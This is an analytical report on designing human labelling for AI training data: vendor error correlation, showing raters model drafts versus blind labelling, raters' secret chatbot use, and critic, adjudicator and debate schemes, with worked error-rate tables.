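The closest thing to a full comparison of vendors comes from legal document review. When a company must hand over documents in a lawsuit or an investigation, it often hires a firm to read them and mark the "responsive" ones, those relevant to the request. Barnett and Godjevac, in *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?*, analyse a pilot that a client ran to choose such a firm. Five review vendors and two law firms each coded the same 28,209 documents, grouped into about 12,000 families of emails and their attachments. All seven groups received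 the same manual and about three hours of training in the subject, then applied their own quality checks.

The groups marked between 23% and 54% of the families as responsive. Any two groups agreed on 66% to 85% of families, and all seven agreed on 43%. The client had planned to use one law firm's coding as the reference and later added the second firm's, but it considered neither accurate enough and never determined which vendor was best.

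Much of the disagreement arose because the firms differed in strictness, despite sharing a manual and training. Group B marked 54% of the families and group D 23%, so they had to disagree on at least 31%. They disagreed on 34%, so D marked almost no families that B had not. Across all 21 pairs of groups, the average disagreement was 25%, and Barnett and Godjevac's figures imply that differences in how many families the groups marked account for at least 14 of those 25 percentage points.

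Strictness matters less when raters choose between two answers, because neither choice is more lenient than the other. It can still affect how strongly raters say they prefer an answer, as with the vendor in NVIDIA's data whose raters hedged.

An earlier study, *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010), gives a rough estimate of ρw. Two teams of five, both from the same review provider, recoded 5,000 documents that lawyers had reviewed about two years earlier for a US Justice Department investigation of a merger. Neither team saw the original decisions. Team A agreed with the original review on 75.6% of documents and Team B on 72.0%, but the two teams agreed with each other on only 70.3%.

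Those percentages make the two teams look less alike than they were. The original review marked only 9.8% of the documents as responsive, compared with 24.2% for Team A and 28.8% for Team B, and when a review marks so few, much of its agreement with other reviews is expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.24 between the two teams. The published counts give a kappa of about 0.16 between Team A and the original review, and 0.15 between Team B and the original review.

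If the original decisions were correct, Team A was wrong on 24% of the documents, Team B on 28%, and both on 11.3%. If the teams' errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 6.8%. This implies a ρw of about 0.23, though the true figure is probably lower, because the calculation also counts a shared error whenever the original review was wrong and both teams were right. Roitblat and colleagues did not believe they had a solid enough standard to say which documents were relevant.

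The study also shows that adjudicating only disagreements can miss errors that both teams make. A senior lawyer from the client company settled the 1,487 documents on which the teams disagreed. No one adjudicated the 580 that both teams had marked as responsive, although the original reviewers had marked 428 of those as not responsive.

Taking ρw from one legal study and a between-firm figure from the other would not give a usable comparison, because the studies differed in their documents, training and share of relevant material. These differences evidently affected agreement more than whether the reviewers had the same employer, since the two teams from a single provider had a lower kappa than any pair of groups in the seven-way pilot, where the lowest was 0.34. A usable comparison requires pairs within and between vendors on the same items.

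Machine learning research covers the quality of vendors' work more than the correlation between their errors. In *Quality Assured*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024) hired four annotation companies and workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, Mechanical Turk, to outline surgical instruments in the same images. About 20% of the Mechanical Turk work was spam (deliberately careless work done for the payment), while the companies delivered none. Each company's share of images without severe errors was also at least twice that of the Mechanical Turk workers, and the median company charged 61% less than Mechanical Turk.

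Rädsch and colleagues then compared each company's labels before and after its internal checks. With detailed instructions, the checks did not change median accuracy at two companies and improved it by less than 2% at the other two. Better instructions helped far more. If preference labelling works the same way, vendors' separate quality checks will do little to make their errors differ, and the guideline they all receive from the client will have the largest effect on those errors. However, outlining an instrument requires less judgement than choosing between two answers, and the researchers did not report whether the companies made their errors on the same images.

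Two vendors can also err in the same direction. Kohlenberg, Horns and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels*, asked two vendors to label the same 2,000 customer reviews with any uses for the product that the reviewer mentioned. The researchers, who labelled the reviews as experts, found uses in about 30% of them, vendor A in 24% and vendor B in 18%. The vendors may share an error, but the percentages do not show whether they missed the same reviews. If every use the vendors found was genuine, A missed about a fifth of the reviews with uses and B about two-fifths, and those could be entirely different reviews.

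The vendors also differed in quality. When Kohlenberg and colleagues trained the same small model on each set of labels, it scored 0.296 with vendor A's labels, 0.179 with vendor B's and 0.598 with the experts', on a scale from 0 to 1. The research team also supplied the test labels, which probably favoured the experts' training labels but doesn't explain the gap between the vendors.

Meta has acknowledged a similar effect without publishing figures. *Llama 2* (2023), its paper on one of its language models, reports that different vendors and platforms can lead to "markedly different downstream model performance". The remark concerns example answers that people wrote for the model to imitate, not comparisons between answers.

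### How independence leaks away

Separate vendors may draw on the same people. Many raters are freelancers who can sign up with several vendors, and vendors can recruit through outside agencies. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article about people who train AI models, follows a worker with the pseudonym Katya, who first found the vendor Mercor through a job advertisement from another company, Crossing Hurdles. After Mercor hired her, its managers referred to the AI developer only as "the client". A rater in her position who also worked for a second vendor could not tell whether both projects were for the same developer.

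There seem to be no public figures on how many raters work for more than one vendor, or on how often vendors share subcontractors. The table above gives an idea of how much this overlap could matter. Suppose ρw is 0.3 and ρb would be 0.1 if the vendors were fully separate. If half of all cross-vendor pairs have the same background and err together as often as raters at the same vendor do, the average ρb rises to 0.2. With two vendors and six raters, the effective number then falls from 3.2 to 2.7, which removes more than half of the second vendor's benefit.

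In specialist work, the same person may label an item twice, once for each vendor. If two vendors each choose two raters at random from the same 20 specialists, the chance that at least one person labels the item for both is about one in five. A developer could detect this by asking vendors to use the same coded identifier for the same person, though vendors may be reluctant to reveal whom they employ.

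Shared training can have the same effect even when the vendors have no staff in common. Raters who learned to judge answers at one vendor keep their habits when they move to another. The client's onboarding slides, worked examples and answers to questions also reach every vendor, as they did in the legal pilot. Clarifications create the same dilemma with several vendors as with separate teams.

### Why AI companies use or change vendors

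Companies and reporters have given mostly commercial reasons for recent changes of vendor. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, then one of the largest vendors, and hired its founder. Storyboard18's *Google to sever ties with Scale AI following Meta's significant stake* reports that Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to spend about $200 million with the company that year but now intended to leave. It adds that Scale's customers worried that a competitor might learn their research priorities. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reports that OpenAI also wound down its work with Scale, which had handled only a small fraction of its data needs.

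Much of this work went to several other vendors. Sacra's investment research report *Meta's Scale stake triggers customer exodus* attributes the speed of the shift partly to low switching costs and cites a description of labelling as a commodity service. That description may be true of simple tasks, but it doesn't fit well with SAM 3, whose annotation involved weekly meetings and growing guidelines.

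Security and continuity are also reasons to hire several vendors. Mercor, whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, suffered a cyberattack in March 2026. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by July. A developer that relied on one vendor would have to stop collecting labels if it did the same. The article also reports that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, so clients pay roughly $1.50 for every dollar that reaches a rater. This gives large customers a reason to seek competing offers.

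硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the data industry in China and the United States, describes model developers that test purchased data with ablations, training a model with and without the data and comparing the results. They blacklist suppliers whose data is messy. An ablation can reveal that a vendor's labels are useless, but not whether its errors coincide with another vendor's.

None of these motives requires two vendors to label the same item. A developer that wants more capacity can split the work between vendors, and one that wants a backup can keep a second vendor on a small contract. Confidentiality is a reason not to give two vendors the same items, because both companies would then see the same unreleased prompts and answers. The fact that a developer uses many vendors is therefore no evidence that the errors in its labels are less correlated.

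### What several vendors cost

Every additional vendor needs a contract, a security review, a pilot and training. Lambert describes a six-week, $500,000 contract. If a developer split a contract like that between two vendors, each would have to recover its recruitment and training costs from half the work.

Calibration then continues for as long as the project does. The developer has to compare the vendors' labels, explain the differences and check that the explanations worked, and each round makes the vendors more alike. If the vendors differ only in how widely they spread their scores, the developer can instead rescale each vendor's scores to the same average and spread, which is cheaper and doesn't change how the vendors judge items. This is safe only if the vendors received comparable items, because otherwise rescaling also removes real differences between the items.

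Adding a vendor whose errors are more independent may not improve precision if its raters are less accurate. If a developer averages two raters' scores per item, and errors correlate at ρw = 0.3 within a vendor and ρb = 0.1 between vendors, replacing one of two raters from the better vendor with a rater from a worse one improves precision only if the new rater's error variance is less than about 37% higher. Giving the weaker vendor less weight helps, but the developer needs reference labels to set the weight.

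A model can also learn a vendor's habits as if they were facts about the items. If one vendor labels all the programming questions and its raters avoid strong preferences, a reward model will learn that programming answers differ little in quality. It can't distinguish this habit from a real feature of programming. Assigning items to vendors at random keeps vendor and subject from being linked, but it requires every vendor to have raters for every kind of item. A developer may have hired the second vendor because the first had nobody who could judge code.

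## Labelling without seeing a model's draft

Many annotation pipelines show raters a model's draft label and ask them to accept or correct it. In a preference comparison, the draft might be an AI judge's verdict that the second answer is better, perhaps with a short explanation. In the cooked rice example, an AI judge that favours thorough answers would choose the long, wrong answer, and all five raters would start from the same mistake. With blind labelling, raters decide without seeing the draft.

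### How a draft makes errors shared

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) uses a theory from survey research, where a second coder often checks the first coder's work with the codes in view, to explain why drafts influence raters. People avoid effort, and accepting a draft usually takes less effort than correcting it. They also rely on first impressions, so they might stop checking after a run of good drafts. They can trust the source instead of examining the item, and they tend to assume a system has some logic behind its suggestions. Even raters who examine the item may anchor on a plausible draft and end up closer to it than they would have on their own.

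The effect on errors depends on three rates. Let w be the share of drafts that are wrong, u the chance that a rater lets a wrong draft through, and o the chance that a rater replaces a correct draft with a wrong label. If raters decide independently once they have seen the draft, each is wrong with probability

p = wu + (1−w)o

and the error correlation between any two of them is

ρ = w(1−w)(u−o)² / [p(1−p)]

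This is the earlier formula for isolated teams, with wrong drafts in place of hard items. For example, if 15% of drafts are wrong, and raters accept 60% of the wrong drafts but make only 5% of the correct ones wrong, each rater is wrong on 13% of items and ρ is 0.34. The table compares these raters with blind raters who are each wrong on 20% of items.

| How raters work | One rater wrong | Majority of five wrong |
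|---|---|---|
| Blind, ρ = 0 | 20% | 5.8% |
| Blind, ρ = 0.1 | 20% | 9.8% |
| Blind, ρ = 0.3 | 20% | 15% |
| All see the same draft | 13% | 10.3% |

Showing raters a model's draft nearly doubles the majority's error rate if their errors would be independent without it. A developer who checked raters one at a time would miss this and conclude that drafts improve quality. If the correlation between blind raters' errors is ρ = 0.1, drafts make little difference, and at ρ = 0.3 they help. The case for blinding therefore depends on how independent the raters would be without drafts.

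Whether hiding the draft reduces errors also depends on how often the model is wrong. In the example, most raters let a wrong draft through, so hiring more raters who see the draft would only move the majority's error rate towards the model's own rate of 15%. If 5% of drafts were wrong, five raters who saw them would have a majority error rate of 3.5%, which is lower than the rate for five independent blind raters.

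### Convergence on subjective tasks

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, the experiment by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, measured how far drafts pull raters together. The researchers recruited 410 people through Prolific, a website for hiring study participants, to label excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main set had 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccines, with 20 possible tags, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt in each of four conditions:

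- no suggestions
- a list of tags suggested by GPT-4
- the same list, labelled as coming from AI
- GPT-4's tags already highlighted among the answer options

Without suggestions, at least three of the five raters chose 40% of GPT-4's tags. With suggestions, the figure was 81% to 87%, depending on how the interface presented them. Telling raters that the tags came from AI did not prevent this increase. All five raters chose 8% of GPT-4's tags without suggestions and 28% to 38% with them. Raters applied one tag, for people who based their vaccine decisions on data, to 4 excerpts without suggestions and 19 when they saw the plain list.

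Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 as if the raters' majority labels were correct. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from raters who had not seen its suggestions and 0.79 against labels from raters who had. Llama 3.1, tested the same way, scored 0.44 and 0.79. A developer who evaluates a model against labels that began as the model's own drafts is partly comparing the model with itself.

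The suggestions did not save time. Raters averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4, although the groups with suggestions had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Raters who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers, but they did no better or worse on questions that tested whether they understood the task.

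The excerpts have no agreed correct labels, so these results can show that raters converged but not that they were wrong. The experiment does establish that agreement among five raters is much weaker evidence when they have all seen the same tags than when they have not.

In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (2026), Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues found a similar pattern in social media comments about the housing market. The same people labelled one set of comments without drafts, then another with drafts from a language model. They agreed much more in the second round, and the mix of labels changed significantly. The model's own labels did not shift in a similar way, so the change probably did not come from a difference between the two sets of comments. The raters had more practice by the second round, which could account for some of the extra agreement. Francis and colleagues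 describe the change as an erosion of subjectivity, which is a loss if a developer wants to know how opinions differ. It matters less when there is a correct answer and the draft is usually right.

### Drafts with known mistakes

To measure how many errors raters miss, researchers need items with known answers. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people on Prolific to check greenhouse gas figures taken from tables in company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a statement that a certain figure was correct "according to the AI". The researchers had prepared the statements themselves and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models make. They scored each person on the last seven tables, four of which came with wrong statements.

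Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a draft. As the theory about effort predicts, they rejected fewer drafts and let more errors through. But they also rejected fewer correct drafts, and their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66% for the other participants. Requiring corrections therefore changed the kind of errors people made more than the number. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the drafts and another correct the rejected ones, so that people don't create extra work for themselves by rejecting a draft.

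Offering half the participants a bonus of £0.75 for finishing in the top 10% had no measurable effect. The bonus may have been too small, or people may already have been doing their best. Some participants saw three correct drafts first and others saw three wrong ones, but this made no meaningful difference to how well they judged the rest. The task had only ten items, so complacency could still build up over weeks of work.

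Attitudes to AI did predict performance among the 1,230 participants who had completed a survey a week earlier. Those who viewed AI more favourably were less accurate and missed more wrong drafts, though they also rejected fewer correct ones. If most of a vendor's raters like AI, they could therefore share a tendency to trust drafts, even if the vendor trains them well.

Detection depended most on the type of mistake. Participants caught the mistake in 82% of drafts with a mistyped number and about 77% of drafts that gave a figure for the wrong year or category, but in only 31% of drafts where they had to understand the labelling rules to see it. If five such raters reviewed each draft independently, a majority would catch about 92% of the wrong-year and wrong-category mistakes but only 18% of the mistakes about the rules, which is fewer than a single rater would catch.

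However, the experiment had no group that worked without drafts, and people who didn't understand the rules might have made the same mistakes without them. One table supports this explanation. Its draft was correct, but recognising this required specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants accepted it. The rest erred because they lacked that knowledge, not because they deferred to the AI. Clearer rules might prevent more of these errors than hiding the drafts would. Still, Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which errors made with drafts were more systematic and less random than those made without them.

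### Evidence in favour of drafts

*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026) reports a pilot in which drafts saved time with little apparent harm. Eighteen university volunteers each marked and labelled the events in ten surveillance-style videos, five from scratch and five with a model's draft. The drafts cut the average time per video by 23%, from 190 seconds to 146. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the volunteers' work matched a human consensus about equally well with drafts (0.64) and without (0.63).

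The volunteers also left only 24% of the proposed segments unchanged and relabelled about half. Agreement between them rose, mainly because they placed the beginnings and ends of events more consistently, while the variety of labels hardly changed. Convergence on timing is mostly harmless, since it rarely matters whether two people mark the end of a fight a second apart.

But the consensus is a weak test of whether the drafts misled people, because Gutiérrez and colleagues built it from all six annotations of each video, including those made with drafts. If a draft had led several volunteers to the same error, the consensus would have shifted towards that error too. The volunteers also never deleted a proposed segment, which suggests that they worked within the model's overall segmentation even when they changed its details.

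*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), a translation study from Google, includes a better comparison. Professional translators marked the errors in machine-translated news, then revised existing sets of marks without being told whether these came from themselves, a colleague or one of two automatic systems. To assess the automatic drafts, the researchers used a reference set of marks that other translators had made from scratch and a person had then revised. In almost every comparison, translators who started from an automatic draft agreed with this reference more than those who started from scratch.

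Riley and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of revision to finding errors that the first pass had missed. For every error marked in an automatic draft, the translators marked roughly two more, so the drafts did not stop them from looking for others. A drafted verdict on a preference comparison might do more harm, because it answers the whole question and leaves the rater nothing to add.

The researchers also planted false error marks on randomly chosen words. The median translator kept 8.8% of them in Chinese–English texts and 13.5% in English–German texts, but one translator kept 78.8%. These rates probably understate how often translators would accept a real system's false marks, which would tend to fall on more plausible words. The automatic drafts came from GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are far weaker than current models. A current model's draft would contain fewer mistakes,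 but they might be harder to spot.

### Why the time saved depends on the task

Drafts saved 23% of the time spent marking events in videos, 12% for reviewing Chinese–English translations and 2% for English–German ones, but saved no time for tagging conversations. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), experts who extracted details of events from text adopted 60% of a model's suggestions and finished 25% sooner.

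The difference plausibly comes from how long it takes to enter an answer. Without a draft, a rater reads the item, decides and enters a label. With one, the rater has to read the draft too, but enters a label only if the draft needs changing. If entering a label takes e seconds, reading the draft takes d seconds and a share f of drafts need changing, then the time saved per item is

saving = (1−f)e − d

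provided that the rater examines the item just as carefully. Entering an answer is slow when raters must mark segments in a video or copy details out of a document. It is quick when they only tick a box.

A model's draft can save little time on preference comparisons, because recording a choice is quick. If a rater takes two minutes to read a pair of answers and five seconds to record a choice, even a perfect draft that took no time to read could save only 4% of the rater's time. A much larger saving would suggest that raters were reading the answers less carefully. Drafts could save more time if raters also had to write a justification, but then all of them might submit versions of the same explanation.

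Hiding the model's draft from raters adds little time to plain comparisons but much more to tasks with a lot of marking or typing. If drafts cut labelling time by 23%, a blind label takes about 30% longer than one made with a draft, so five blind labels take as long as six and a half made with drafts. Blind labels also tend to agree less with each other, partly because raters don't share a starting point.

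### Keeping some of the labels blind

As a compromise between showing raters the model's draft and hiding it, a developer can have them record a judgement first, then see the draft and change their answer if they wish. The developer should store both labels, because only the first is independent of the draft. This takes longer than blind labelling, since raters look at each item a second time. Raters who see the draft after every item might also learn to predict it, so it would be safer to reveal the drafts only after a whole batch.

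*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at the language-learning company Duolingo in which annotators inferred facts about a speaker, such as age group or diet, from a short text. The annotators made their judgements before anyone considered the model's. A senior expert then checked a random sample and some of the cases where annotator and model disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. But the company's experts had also used a model to help them find patterns for the annotation guideline, so a misleading pattern could still have reached every annotator, even though none of them saw a draft label.

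Treating the model as a separate rater can be more useful than showing its answer to a person. If a blind rater is wrong on 20% of two-way choices and the model on 15%, independent errors would make both wrong on only 3%. The other errors would show up as disagreements, and an adjudicator would settle 29% of items. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, both would be wrong on about 7% and the adjudicator would see 20%. The 3% and 7% are both lower than the 13% error rate of the rater who saw drafts in the earlier example, but that rater needed no adjudicator.

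A pipeline can also show drafts on only a random share of items. Comparing these with the items labelled blind shows how much the drafts change people's labels, and an effect as large as the one in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* would be visible quickly. Keeping a fifth of the items blind loses only about a fifth of the time that drafts save. However, this measures the drafts' influence without removing it from the remaining items, where every rater still sees the same draft.

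To protect every item, the developer can instead vary who sees the draft. The next table uses the same rates as the earlier example. The middle column shows the results if blind raters are wrong on 20% of items, whether or not the draft is right. The last column shows the results if they find the same items hard as the model does, and are wrong on 40% of the items with wrong drafts and about 16% of the rest.

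| Blind raters out of five | Majority wrong, unrelated difficulty | Majority wrong, shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 1 | 8.4% | 9.4% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 7.7% |

Under both assumptions, the majority vote is most accurate when one rater sees the draft and four do not. The rater with the draft is more accurate than the others, and one person misled by it can't outvote the other four. The last column is probably more realistic, and it shows little difference between three, four and five blind raters. A developer who wants to keep some of the time savings could therefore let two of the five see drafts while losing little accuracy. The assignment should rotate at random so that the same people are not always blind.

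Planting wrong drafts, as Beck and colleagues and Riley and colleagues did, identifies raters who accept drafts too readily, though it doesn't make any label independent. Ten planted drafts are enough to find extreme cases. A rater who keeps 79% of wrong drafts would keep at least five of the ten about 99% of the time, while a rater who keeps 13% would do so about 0.5% of the time. The developer could then show drafts only to raters who check them. The extra work is modest. Raters spend time on items whose answers the developer already knows, and someone has to invent convincing mistakes. If the planted mistakes are easier to spot than the model's real ones, raters will seem more careful than they are.

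Finally, a developer can give different raters drafts from different models, as Riley and colleagues did for two of the three translators on each document. This preserves most of the time savings, but the raters' errors are only as independent as the models' errors. At the rates in the earlier example, two raters who see the same draft are both wrong on 5.6% of items. This would fall to 1.8% if their drafts came from models with unrelated errors, and to 3.3% if the models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, the average in Kohli's panel of AI judges.

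The two models in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* also produced tags that were more like each other's than like people's. Llama's tags had an F1 score of 0.62 when the researchers treated GPT-4's as correct, well above either model's score against blind raters. Using several models requires running and testing each one, and a weaker model added for variety will produce more wrong drafts. Raters will also disagree more often, which creates more work for adjudicators.

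### Raters who consult chatbots on their own

Blinding fails if raters ask a chatbot for the answer. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that several contractors who helped improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for doing this. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026), the work included evaluation tasks, and internal rules prohibited ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and tools that detect AI-written text. Neither article reports how often this happens, and there appears to be no published measurement for people who compare answers.

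The best available figures come from online surveys with written answers, and they vary widely between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a set of surveys with 250 people in July and August 2025. Based on signs such as pasted text, they suspected chatbot use by fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific and more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports that about 9% of 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025 submitted answers that suggested help from AI or another person, despite measures to deter it.

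Some other estimates are lower and some are higher. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific funded that study and built its detection tool. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users admitted using language models in some of their survey work. This is compatible with a 9% rate in any one survey, since many of them used chatbots only sometimes.

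The damage depends heavily on the share of raters who use chatbots. If chatbot users are assigned at random to items with five raters each, they form a majority on 0.6% of items when they make up 9% of the workforce, 21% when they make up a third, and 94% when they make up 80%. Raters who ask the same chatbot will often copy the same mistake, and different chatbots share some mistakes too. Current rates of chatbot use in preference work could be higher or lower than any of these survey figures. Xu and Malkin collected their data before AI agents that can operate a browser were generally available, and raters may be more tempted to delegate reading two long answers than a five-minute survey.

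Simple attempts to deter workers from using AI have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign that any did, but use there was already low. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced the quality of the answers. The researchers recommend recording keystrokes, which can reveal pasted text but not why someone clicked on one answer rather than another.

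Ordinary quality checks may favour chatbot users. The participants flagged in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. A developer who kept only the most accurate raters could end up with a group that relies on the same few models.

*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a method that needs only the labels. It builds on peer prediction, which scores raters by how informative their labels are about other raters' labels. The method looks for information beyond what a language model could supply, so a rater who only copies the model adds none. It performed well on real datasets, but its designers say it still needs to distinguish better between cheating and productive use of AI. It could also miss raters who use the same chatbot if the developer hasn't tested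 that chatbot, because their agreement might look like human insight.

A developer who can't stop raters from secretly using chatbots may do better to show some of them drafts openly. The pipeline can then record who saw which draft and when, whereas secret use affects an unknown set of labels. This helps only if the remaining raters work without any model's draft, so the developer might pay for supervised sessions for them, at least on the items used to measure error correlation.

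## Raters told to look for faults or to disagree

Hiding a model's draft from raters removes one reason for them to make the same mistake. They can still agree on a wrong label, however, and a pipeline that adjudicates only disagreements will not review that label. To have such labels reviewed, a developer can assign a rater to argue against the current label, pay a rater for each fault that an adjudicator confirms, or recruit a rater who sincerely sees the task differently from the rest.

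An assigned critic may have to attack labels they think are correct, so only the argument is informative. A critic paid for each confirmed fault chooses which labels to challenge, and that choice is informative too. A recruited dissenter only labels the items, and any disagreement is sincere.

### Why opposition alone adds nothing

A rater who always gives the opposite of another rater's label produces the lowest possible error correlation. On two-way choices, exactly one of the two labels is wrong every time, so ρ = −1. But the second label adds no information, because it can be predicted from the first. The formula for the effective number of raters still gives infinity, because its denominator is zero. The formula measures only how much the share of wrong labels varies between items, and here that share is always half.

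When two raters agree, a third who was told to disagree is outvoted whether the two are right or wrong, so the extra vote changes nothing. Averaging is worse because the extra score can weaken a correct label. If three raters correctly score a pair of answers at 2 and a critic told to disagree enters −2, the average falls to 1, and a strong preference becomes a weak one. The developer should therefore store objections separately from ordinary labels.

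An objection helps when it gives someone a specific reason to look again. In the cooked rice example, the rater who knew the right answer was outvoted. If that rater had noted that the long answer overstated the safe storage time by a week, an adjudicator could have checked it in a minute.

### The critic and the adjudicator

Suppose all the raters agree on 1,000 labels, of which 100 are wrong. A critic reads them all and objects to 60 of the wrong labels and 90 of the correct ones. An adjudicator decides the 150 disputed cases and is right 90% of the time, which corrects 54 wrong labels and makes 9 correct ones wrong. The number of wrong labels falls from 100 to 55: 40 that the critic missed, 6 that the adjudicator failed to correct, and the 9 new mistakes.

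The next table changes only the number of false alarms.

| Correct labels challenged | Cases to adjudicate | Correct labels spoiled | Wrong labels left | Cases per net error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 46 | 1.1 |
| 90 | 150 | 9 | 55 | 3.3 |
| 270 | 330 | 27 | 73 | 12 |
| 450 | 510 | 45 | 91 | 57 |
| 540 | 600 | 54 | 100 | No gain |

If a share q of the objections are justified and the adjudicator is right with probability a, each objection removes on average

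qa − (1−q)(1−a) = q − (1−a)

wrong labels. The design therefore reduces errors only if the share of justified objections is higher than the adjudicator's error rate. In the original example, 40% of objections are justified and the adjudicator errs on 10%, so each objection removes 0.3 errors. With an adjudicator who erred on 40% of cases, the critic would achieve nothing.

When an assigned critic must object to all 1,000 labels, only 10% of the objections are justified, so objecting achieves nothing unless the arguments themselves make the adjudicator more accurate. It is safer to let the critic skip labels that look right.

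Telling raters to look for faults or to disagree stops being worthwhile well before it stops reducing errors. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of a comment from OpenAI's automated code reviewer as the chance that the comment is right times the cost it saves, minus the cost of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the cost of a false alarm. With 270 false alarms in the example, adjudication is worthwhile only if removing a wrong label is worth more than the cost of 12 adjudications.

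If the critic's reviews are counted too, and each takes as long as an adjudication, the original example uses 1,150 judgements to remove 45 errors, or about 26 per error. The result also depends on the critic noticing what the raters missed. A critic who works from the same flawed guideline might object to only 30 of the 100 wrong labels, which would leave 82 errors after adjudication.

### Objections that persuade too well

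The example assumes that the adjudicator is equally accurate whether an objection is right or wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) measured how lay judges respond to both kinds of objection. Its 68 judges, half with mainstream and half with sceptical beliefs about COVID-19, decided whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, a single AI adviser argued for an assigned answer, much like an assigned critic. When the adviser correctly opposed a judge's first answer, 74.7% of the judges switched to the right one, but when it wrongly opposed a correct first answer, only 49.3% kept that answer.

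If those rates applied to the worked example, the critic's 60 justified objections would correct 45 labels and its 90 mistaken ones would introduce 46 errors. The 1,000 labels would then contain 101 errors instead of 100. An expert who can look things up should resist bad arguments better than these judges did, although experts also make mistakes.

Hearing both sides protected people from bad arguments. Overall accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% when two AI advisers argued for opposite answers, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one adviser. Judging from the published figures for judges with mainstream beliefs, a two-sided debate corrected about 43% of their wrong first answers and turned about 13% of their right ones wrong. At those rates, the worked example would have 86 wrong labels, compared with 108 after the same group heard only an opposing adviser.

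*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, as the debater. Across five experiments, 507 people judged statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Two-sided debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged. When language models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

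A developer could apply this by giving the adjudicator the case for the original label as well as the objection. But two-sided argument doesn't always help. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check AI-written sentences for factual accuracy. On the 280 sentences where the AI assistant was least confident, people who saw two opposed AI arguments did no better or worse than those who worked alone. Jain and colleagues suggest that the raters may have ignored the arguments. The raters could research the claims online, which might have made the arguments less useful.

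Showing raters only search results and quotations from sources raised their accuracy on those sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. The benefit disappeared in a later round, when the raters had more practice. In that round, assistance that included the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A critic's objection should therefore quote the evidence and leave the verdict to the adjudicator.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

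In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments that compared sincere dissent with assigned dissent. In the first, four people sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. Each participant read that two others also favoured a low sum and, in the groups with dissent, that one wanted a high sum. The experimenters had written all the messages in advance. Participants who believed the dissenter was sincere considered both sides. Those who knew that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate read the same arguments but produced more thoughts supporting their own position.

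The second experiment, published in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), used a management problem to compare a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates. The group did not know the first advocate's real opinion, knew that the second disagreed with the assigned argument, and knew that the third believed it. Only the sincere dissenter led participants to think of more and better solutions. The three advocates did equally poorly, so even an advocate who believed the argument lost the benefit once the group knew it had been assigned.

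*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports a similar result from 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups whose members really favoured different options were less prone to look only for information that supported their preference. Assigning a devil's advocate was less effective.

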